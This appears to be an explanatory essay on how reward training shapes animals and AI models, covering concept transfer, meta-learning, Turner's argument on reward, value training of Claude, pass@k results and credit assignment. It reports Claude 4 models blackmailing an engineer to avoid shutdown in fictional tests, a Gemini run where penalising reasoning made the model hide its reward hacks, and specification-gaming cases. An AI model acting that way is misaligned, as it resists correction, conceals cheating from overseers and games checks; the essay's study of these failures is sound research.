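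Rhesus monkeys, like pigeons, showed more transfer as the number of training pictures grew, but they needed fewer pictures. Katz, Wright and Jocelyne Bachevalier reported in 2002 that the monkeys showed no transfer after training on eight pictures and complete transfer after 128. Pigeons needed about 256. Animals that kept practising with a fixed set of pictures didn't improve in the same way, so the gain came from the variety of pictures rather than from practice or repeated testing.

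Doubling the number of pictures quadruples the number of pairs, so there is more to memorise, while the rule "same" stays as simple as before. With 128 pictures, there are 16,384 pairs. This suggests that variety helps by making the pairs harder to memorise than the rule is to learn. The animals still needed thousands of rewarded trials to learn a distinction that a child can grasp from one instruction.

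A learner that transfers well to new items may still have learned only something close to the intended concept. Edward Wasserman and Michael Young trained pigeons to tell displays of 16 identical icons from displays of 16 different ones, and the birds could do this with new icons as well. But when a display contained only a few icons, the pigeons tended to treat different icons as though they were the same. Their responses tracked the display's entropy, the quantity also used to measure the information in a reward. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and any number of identical icons has none. The birds had apparently learned to respond to how mixed a display was, which earned them the same food during training as learning "different" would have.

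### Can reward teach a learner how to learn?

The psychologist Harry Harlow found a more general kind of abstraction in 1949. He showed rhesus monkeys 344 pairs of objects, one pair at a time, with food always under the same object in each pair. The monkeys had 50 trials with each of the first 32 pairs, six with each of the next 200 and about nine with each of the last 112, or about 3,800 in all.

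On the first trial with any pair, a monkey can only guess. The result gives it one bit of information, which is enough to solve the problem. If there was food under the object it chose, it should keep choosing that object, and if there wasn't, it should switch. Early on, the monkeys learned each pair gradually and did little better than chance on the second trial. By the end, they were right on about 97% of second trials. Harlow called this a learning set. The monkeys had learned a rule that applied to objects they had never seen, which let them learn new pairs as fast as one-bit rewards allow.

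Meta-reinforcement learning does the same with machines. The network has a memory that carries over from one trial to the next, and its input includes its previous action and reward. Ordinary reward training slowly adjusts the weights over thousands of tasks. Because the memory is reset for each task, the network can do well only if its weights contain a general procedure for working out what the current task rewards. Researchers then freeze the weights and give the network a new task, so any improvement must come from activity in its memory.

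Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in 2018 with a simulated version of Harlow's task. After training, with its weights frozen, the network guessed on the first trial with a new pair of images and chose correctly from the second trial on. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent of 2023 applied the idea to a 3D world with an enormous range of tasks. It could explore an unfamiliar task and master it within a few attempts. Agents trained on a larger pool of tasks adapted better.

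These results show that reward can produce more than narrow habits. Both monkeys and networks learned from rewards alone to "stay with what worked, otherwise switch", which is a relation between a choice and its outcome. But they learned new problems quickly only after a great deal of slow learning, and this ability carries over only to tasks with a similar structure. For example, a network trained on Harlow's task would not have learned that the food might move to the other object halfway through.

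The same approach is harder to apply to a concept like "fair". Harlow could mark every trial correctly because he had hidden the food himself. To reward fairness over thousands of varied cases, someone must be able to recognise it in each one.

### What does a reward strengthen?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) offers an explanation of why different learners take different lessons from the same rewards. Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by making certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation. He thinks people misread reward as a description of the goal, which the agent then adopts.

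The policy-gradient formula fits this description. The reward sets only the size and sign of the update, so two networks with different weights can change in different ways after the same action and reward. Turner thinks it is easier to extend a concept a network already has than to create a new one. His example is an agent that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. A single update could teach it to run from large furry animals in general.

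Turner uses this to dispute the common prediction that a sufficiently intelligent reward-trained agent will want reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts litter in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about litter and bins, so training strengthens those patterns. The robot may later discover what the button does, but its training has not strengthened button-pressing, so it has no particular reason to start pressing it.

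One argument for the prediction is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who want other things. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison, giving food and love as examples.

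The argument has several weak points, and Turner concedes some of them. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, then withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients. It can't be right in general because, in the first section's four-answer example, a failed guess of A strengthened B, C and D, which the learner had not chosen. In 2023 he added that the essay covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a learned model of the world. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction does aim at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it.

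Another objection is that real graders make mistakes. In Turner's example of the red goal, reward arrives if and only if the agent reaches the goal, so seeking reward has no advantage over seeking the goal. But if a test suite accepts some wrong programs, a policy that does whatever passes the tests will get more reward than one that tries to write correct programs, and training will favour it. Turner could answer that such a policy has learned to pass tests, not to want reward, but the difference may not matter much to someone relying on the program.

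Meta-reinforcement learning creates another difficulty. A network trained on Harlow's task receives the reward as an input and has learned to choose whichever object the reward appears under. On such tasks, it nearly meets Turner's own definition of a reward optimiser. He allows for something like this, noting that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking because it helps with all of them, whereas a task-specific skill helps with only one.

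Turner also says he has not analysed what happens when a pretrained language model enters reward training. This gap matters now because a language model has read about tests, graders and reward before it receives any reward. If training tends to build on existing concepts, it could build on "what the grader wants" as well as on honesty and fairness.

The essay offers no experiments, and CoinRun can't decide between Turner's account and a plainer one, since the ambiguity of the training levels would explain the result under either. The idea that existing concepts shape what a reward teaches is nonetheless well supported. The 13-parameter updates that improved a model's mathematics, for example, relied on skill it already had. (The next section takes up the question of whether reward adds abilities that a language model lacked.)

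### Teaching values by cases and by reasons

Developers of language models face both obstacles when they try to teach values. They can't train a model on every situation in which it might lie or cause harm, and good behaviour in the situations they do train it on is compatible with many principles.

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model chose the harmful option, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

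Their first attempt used about 10,000 examples of an AI facing a similar dilemma and refusing the harmful option. For the second, they had a model write its answers under extra instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training. These examples ended in the same refusals but also explained the ethical reasons. In another set, the user faced the dilemma and asked for advice about achieving a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight.

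| Training examples | Amount of text | Harmful option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons, larger set | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on refusals alone had surprisingly little effect, given how closely the training dilemmas resembled the tests. Adding reasons to the refusals made the training far more effective. The advice examples matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the model never faced the dilemma itself in them. The model trained on them also did best overall on a broader automated audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered too. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model revised each answer to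 fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. As in CoinRun, a model that refuses blackmail in one sort of story may have learned a general principle or only a habit that covers that sort of story.

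Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on ordinary-looking documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% without demonstrating how to handle the test. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs, and that the new documents change how it expects an AI to behave. In support of this, Claude misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

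These experiments compare one kind of written example with another, and most involved no reward. A refusal is a demonstration, which gives the learner more information than a score would. The results therefore show that it is hard to learn a principle from examples of the right action, and rewarding the right action has the same weakness. The researchers say they obtained similar effects when they used the same dilemmas in reward training with suitable rewards, but they give no figures.

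The researchers report one direct test of reward. Anthropic's reward training against harmful requests had consisted almost entirely of plain conversations. They kept the users' requests but added descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed, and more varied background instructions. Scores on the dilemma tests then improved faster during training. The effect was small, but it fits the results from pigeons and CoinRun, where more varied cases produced broader learning.

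The quality of the reward also limits what it can teach. When the researchers chose training examples by the score of a preference model, a network that rates answers in place of a human judge, the results were even worse than with plain refusals. They believe the preference model was poor at rating how an AI should behave in these dilemmas. They also don't expect reasons and documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

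Other evidence also suggests that values come mainly from the text a model learns from. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers report in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that most safety-related properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised training, not reinforcement learning. They had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini.

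### When the reward teaches the wrong lesson

Google has described a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty taught the model something its developers did not want. The developers accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task) to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

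If all these figures count the same hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open, and by the end there were 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while open hacks fell by only a tenth. In a comparable run with no visible reasoning for the penalty to act on, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

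A model can avoid a penalty on incriminating words either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. In CoinRun, the two concepts earned equal rewards, and the agent's own biases determined which one it learned. Here the unwanted lesson earned more, because a silent hack avoided the penalty and still collected the reward for the task. More training of this kind would probably make the problem worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

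Seven months after Anthropic's work on ethical dilemmas, Lindsey (2026) wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gives no figures for this judgement, which covers training on written examples as well as on rewards. It suggests that the success with advice and documents is still the exception, and that giving a model reasons makes broad learning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Lindsey's team now studies models' internal activity partly to predict how particular training will affect behaviour in other situations, which the scores during training don't show.

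## Why does reward training work so well on language models?

Despite the limits described so far, a few hundred updates of reward training can turn a language model's weak skill into a fairly reliable one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition maths problems. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, rose from 34.5% to 74.4%. Each update used 128 problems with eight attempts at each. At no more than one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 153,600 bits, or about 19 kilobytes, the size of a 3,000-word text file.

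Part of the gain may come from better presentation of answers. Yue and colleagues deliberately left worked examples out of their prompts, and without them, models that hadn't had reward training often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers. But larger training runs have produced gains that formatting can't explain.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The first large case that a developer described openly was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company started from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. Each of the 10,400 updates used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for about 5.3 million attempts in total. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. At one bit per attempt, the rewards for correctness came to less than 0.7 megabytes.

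The accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when scored on its most common answer from 16 attempts at each question. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of these behaviors.

At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the improvement therefore came from extra computation on each question. A model can learn to write longer answers from very little information, and the additional reasoning can then produce much of the gain in accuracy.

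### Few bits, but about the task

One proposed explanation for the success of reward training is that all the information in a reward concerns the task. In pretraining, a model has to predict every token, and most of what it learns is irrelevant to any given task. From a textbook proof, for example, it learns how the argument goes, but also whether the writer prefers "hence" or "therefore". A pass/fail reward carries far less information, but with a higher ratio of signal to noise for the task. On this view, pretraining has already supplied the language, facts and methods that the task requires.

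A few bits of information from reward can greatly improve a model that already has the skill it needs. Suppose a model works carefully on 10% of its attempts at some type of problem and succeeds on 90% of those. On the other attempts it rushes and succeeds 20% of the time. Its overall pass rate is 27%, but it would be 90% if the model always worked carefully. Picking out the careful habit takes only −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, whereas learning to work carefully from scratch would take many more.

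This fits the earlier results in which training 13 parameters improved a model's mathematics, and in which models learned a film line only if they already produced it occasionally. It also explains the contrast with Atari agents, which started with random weights and had to learn everything from reward, including how to interpret the screen. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that reward training on chess puzzles produced only limited strategic reasoning in language models, and suggested that the models had seen too little chess in pretraining.

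In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured how reward training depends on pretraining. They built small chess models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, so that they could control all the training data. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then imitated written-out lines of possible play, and finally received rewards for solving puzzles. The reward was 1 only if every move in the puzzle was right.

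Models that predicted human moves better before reward training scored higher after it. The rank correlation between prediction error and final score was −0.93 with a small amount of reward training and −0.99 with a large amount, so pretraining almost completely determined the models' final ranking. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. When total computing was small, it was best to use almost all of it for pretraining. The best share for reward training grew as total computing increased, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern in mathematics across 14 stages of pretraining.

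The signal-to-noise argument needs a qualification, because the reward depends only on success but the update applies it to every token in the attempt. The update therefore also pushes the model in random directions. As Morris and colleagues argued, these pushes mostly cancel over many attempts. By contrast, the pull towards a textbook writer's phrasing is consistent, so more data strengthens it.

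### Does imitating one's own successes do worse?

Supporters of this explanation also point out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts reportedly works less well than training it on reward. Imitation provides a target for every token, so it seems to give the model far more information than one reward per attempt. If the number of bits were what mattered, imitation should work much better than reward.

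This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model wrote those tokens itself. The only new information is which attempts passed, which the reward already provided. Imitating a fresh batch of successes is a policy-gradient update with a baseline of zero, where each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. Imitation lacks the push away from failures, and in practice it also tends to reuse attempts that no longer resemble what the current model would write.

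In the forgetting experiments described earlier, Shen, Milani and colleagues trained a fresh model to imitate the successful solutions from a reward-training run on programming, in shuffled order. The model achieved about nine-tenths of the gain from reward training. This overstates how well imitation works on its own, though, because a model that was improving through reward had already found the solutions.

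### Does reward add abilities or select among them?

If pretraining supplies the skills, perhaps reward only selects among them. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a single problem with pass rate *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large *k* measures what a model can do even if only rarely. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 2%, but its average pass@256 is 99.4%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@256 drops to 50%.

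Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The table tracks the GRPO run from the start of this section.

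| Updates | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME at least once in 1,024 attempts. The reward-trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original had solved all but one of those.

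Lucky guesses could inflate these figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful attempts on the hardest questions. They were able to judge six questions that the original model had answered correctly, and five of those had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. Programming gives stronger evidence, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of unit tests.

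They conclude that the reward-trained models are still limited by the original models' abilities. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning outperformed its original at every number of attempts. They also tried six reward-training methods, and each left pass@1 more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. On this evidence, reward training had not even turned most of the original's occasional successes into reliable ones.

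The run in the table used only 2,000 training problems, however, and by update 450 the model had seen each one about 29 times. Between updates 150 and 450, its accuracy rose by 16.4 points on those problems but only 3.2 points on new ones. Some of the narrowing may come from overtraining on a small set of problems.

*ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, replied that longer and more varied training can extend what a model is able to do. Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 updates on problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. On some tasks, the starting model failed however many attempts it made, while the trained model succeeded. The improvement was greatest where the starting model was weak. On some maths tests where it already did well, coverage narrowed, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model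 had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it did not have to learn this from reward.

Other studies suggest that the result depends on how much room there is to improve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found in a controlled study that reward training raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left enough room and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach. In the experiments on forgetting, training with replay more than doubled the initially low share of letter sums that a model could solve in 64 attempts. In maths, where the share started high, standard training lowered it and replay recovered most of the loss. At least some of the narrowing is therefore forgetting, which better training can reduce. The curriculum in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise let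 models solve some problems they had failed in all 256 attempts.

### What changes inside a chess model

Researchers can examine the effect of reward training closely in chess, because they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues compared these probabilities before and after reward training. If reward only sharpened existing preferences, each move's new probability would be proportional to its old one raised to a fixed power above 1. On average, the models did sharpen in this way, but the rule fitted only moderately well and the amount of sharpening varied a lot between positions.

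On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's three most likely moves. In other hard positions, it reinforced the wrong move that the model already rated most likely, which helps explain why pass@1 rose throughout training while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. The models learned to consider more alternatives at each point but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

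A move with a probability below 5% isn't strictly new to the model, but a long solution can be out of reach even if every step is familiar. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It would find the whole proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so no practical pass@k test would detect the ability. It would find a five-step proof once in 32 attempts, often enough to learn from. If practice on short proofs raised its accuracy on each step to 99%, and the skill carried over, the model would complete the long proof 37% of the time. By selecting among steps the model could already take, reward would have produced an ability it had never shown.

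Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. The experiments show that reward training is good at making a model reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. It can also enable a model to solve harder problems than it could before, when the training problems lead up to them.

### Does reward bring depth without breadth?

In the Oxford AIGI essay of October 2025, Toby Ord predicted that reward training would make models very good at the tasks they practise without making them more capable in general. He pointed to DeepMind's game-playing agents. The Go system was superhuman but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child, and training an agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for that agent to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody has deliberately chosen. Users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities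 that surprised even the developers, and Ord expected far fewer such surprises from reward training. By then, reasoning models had already succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad and agents had completed difficult software engineering tasks. Ord counted these as major successes for reward training, but pointed out that they came in subjects the labs had chosen for it.

Uneven skills within a single field may have a related explanation. Some models, for example, excel at programming contests but leave obvious bugs in ordinary code. A success gets the same reward whether it came from a general method or from matching the problem to a familiar pattern. Suppose a model uses a pattern-matching shortcut in 50% of attempts and a general method in 1%. The shortcut succeeds 80% of the time, the general method 95%, and everything else 20%, so the average pass rate is about 51%. In a softmax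 policy, the average push on each option is its probability times its advantage over that average, so the shortcut's score initially rises 33 times as fast as the general method's. As the model comes to rely on the shortcut, it tries the better method less often.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested how far reward training carries over to new environments. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments, then tested them in the other four. The table gives the results for the larger model in percentage points.

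| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the environments where it had trained and 3.4 elsewhere. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points. Transfer depended on what the environments had in common. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI instead lowered the WebShop score to 10.3%, because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and the model had come to rely on the list.

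Within an environment, the training carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones. A model that practised only on easy WebShop tasks improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on the hard ones. Training in several environments, either in turn or all at once, also gave good results in all of them. One model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft lost only 0.2 points on WebShop.

These results support Ord's prediction for small models trained in a single setting. They don't show that the narrowness comes from the few bits in a reward, because Xi and colleagues didn't compare reward with supervised training on the same tasks, and supervised training might have carried over no better. The results also suggest that developers can get breadth by training on many kinds of task, though they then have to build those tasks, whereas pretraining gets its variety from existing text.

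### Taste and the choice of problems

Taste here means the ability to judge which long and uncertain projects are worth pursuing. According to an argument made in May 2026, models lag in taste because their training gives them practice at carrying out tasks but little at choosing them. In pretraining, a model has no influence on what it sees next. In reward training it chooses its own steps, but somebody else has usually set the problem, and success comes too late and too rarely to teach much about choosing directions. On this account, the gap is visible in long-form writing and research direction.

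The lack of practice comes from how developers set up the training, not from reward itself. They could let a model choose its own problems and reward it for the results. The argument also includes no measurements of taste, so we can't tell from it how far models lag or whether they are catching up.

### How much of a model's training is reward?

The released version of DeepSeek-R1 shows how closely developers mix reward with imitation. R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning and followed instructions poorly, so DeepSeek alternated between reward training and imitation for R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores after each stage. The last column shows how often an automated judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model.

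| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reward only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1, first stage | Imitating thousands of examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1, second stage | Reward, mainly for reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, third stage | Imitating about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | Reward for reasoning and for preferred answers | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

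Reward training and imitation depend on each other so closely that it is hard to divide the credit. Reward training produced solutions that a model could then learn from efficiently by imitation. The first-stage examples were R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another model had rewritten to be easier to read. Imitating a few thousand of them was enough to reach 59.0% on AIME, whereas R1-Zero had started reward training at 15.6%. About 600,000 of the third-stage examples were correct solutions from the second-stage model. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on these and 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other general tasks, and the resulting model did better on AIME than the second-stage model.

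The final stage combined checkable rewards with scores from preference models. It ran for 1,700 updates, but DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

Many developers now add another stage before reward training, called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text that resembles the tasks to come. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found that, for the same amount of computing, including mid-training worked significantly better than using reward alone. Mid-training raises the pass rate before reward training begins, so the model can learn from more of its attempts.

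Even R1-Zero, the purest of these examples, depended heavily on its starting model, V3-Base. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock it. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes the training as moving a correct answer from somewhere among the model's 15 most likely guesses to the top. The article adds that V3-Base learned from public web data that may have included the output of OpenAI's models or others. If so, some of the reasoning that appeared during R1-Zero's training may have come from models that had already learned it.

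## Can one reward be divided among the steps that earned it?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason with the same advantage assigned to every token in an attempt, but this method gets noisier as attempts get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites software-repair agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent fails because of one wrong command on turn 3, dozens of good commands after it get the same penalty. Zhang counts 56 methods for dividing credit more precisely in language models, from January 2024 to July 2026.

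### A signal at every step

The classic approach is to predict the reward while the episode is still running. A value function V(s) estimates the reward still to come from situation *s*. Sutton introduced temporal-difference learning in 1988, in which a learner learns from changes in its own predictions instead of waiting for the outcome. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error:

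δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after the step, *r* is any reward received during the step, and γ is the discount factor. The error is positive if the step turns out better than the learner expected.

A three-switch version of the lock from earlier gives a reward of 1 if it opens, with no discounting (γ = 1). A learner that sets the switches at random, one after another, has a 1 in 8 chance of opening it. The chance rises to 1 in 4 after one right setting and 1 in 2 after two. If V equals these chances, the errors are as follows.

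| Attempt | First switch | Second switch | Third switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | +0.125 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.875 |
| Only the third wrong | +0.125 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| First wrong | −0.125 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

In the middle row the lock stays shut, but the two correct settings still get a positive signal and the third switch gets all of the negative signal. In the last row the later switches get no signal, because the attempt had already failed.

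Each total equals the final reward minus 0.125, the estimate at the start. The values in between cancel:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (R − V₂) = R − V₀

*OPPO* (2026) calls R − V₀ a "credit budget". Better estimates change how the budget is split among the steps but not its size. The cancellation is exact only if the estimates stay fixed during the episode, as Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* points out.

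A good split can remove a lot of noise. In the earlier example, only the first of 10,001 choices mattered. Accurate values would give the other 10,000 an error of zero, so the random pushes on them would disappear.

The learner also has to learn V, which it does by moving V(s) by a fraction of the same error, δ, after each step. Suppose all the values start at zero, the fraction is a half, and the learner opens the lock three times in a row. The first success raises only the value just before the last switch, to 0.5. The value one switch earlier reaches 0.25 after the second success, and the starting value reaches 0.125 after the third. The effect of the reward moves back one step per episode, so the early steps of a long episode can go without useful credit for many episodes.

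Wrong value estimates also give wrong credit. If the learner values its position after one correct switch at 0.05 instead of 0.25, the first correct setting gets −0.075 credit and the second gets +0.45. The total is the same, but training now discourages a correct step. This error is bias, which, unlike noise, does not average out over more attempts while the estimate stays wrong.

PPO usually compromises by crediting each step with its own error plus a shrinking share of the later ones:

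Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the step's own error counts. With λ = 1, the correct first switch in the table's middle row gets −0.125, because the sum includes the failure two steps later. Raising λ therefore makes the result depend less on the value estimates but brings back some of the noise.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

A designer who already knows what progress looks like can add rewards for it, a technique called reward shaping. These added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards its goal. It learned to keep collecting the bonus by riding in a loop. If the agent earns a point for each metre it moves closer and loses none for moving away,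 it gains 10 points on every lap of a circle 10 metres across.

Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the fault on a 20 × 20 grid, with the agent and the goal in opposite corners and a point for every move right or down. At their discount factor of 0.99, alternating between right and left is worth about 50 points, while the bonuses on the shortest route to the goal are worth little more than 30. The agent got worse at reaching the goal as it trained.

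Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form of shaping in 1999. The designer gives each situation a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it looks, and rewards the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving away from the goal now costs what moving towards it earned, so the cyclist finishes each lap with nothing. Over three steps without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to:

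[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Shaping then changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. The terms also cancel with discounting, because the discount on each later reward matches the γ in front of Φ(s′). Ng and his co-authors also proved that no other form of shaping guarantees this if the designer doesn't know how the environment responds to actions.

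If the potential equals the value function, the reward plus the shaping term is the temporal-difference error. A good potential is therefore a value function that the designer supplies in advance. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) studied learners that store a value for each action in each situation. He proved that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Poor shaping can therefore slow learning in the same way as poor initial estimates. If those estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions.

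Shaping of this kind would have no effect on plain GRPO. All the attempts in a group start from the same problem, so their totals and the group average all shift by the same amount, and the advantages don't change. Shaping can help only a method that credits steps separately.

Shaping also can't correct a reward that was wrong to begin with. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. The points were the game's own score, which did not directly reward progress around the course, so there was no correct reward for potential-based shaping to preserve. *Specification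 gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based.

### Sharing out the reward a language model already gets

Value functions have been less useful for language models than for game-playing agents. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) attributes this to the enormous number of possible texts and the rarity of rewards. A critic has to estimate the value of a half-written solution unlike any it was trained on. The paper therefore gives the critic several other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards, for comparison. Training with such a critic outperformed methods that trained only a policy.

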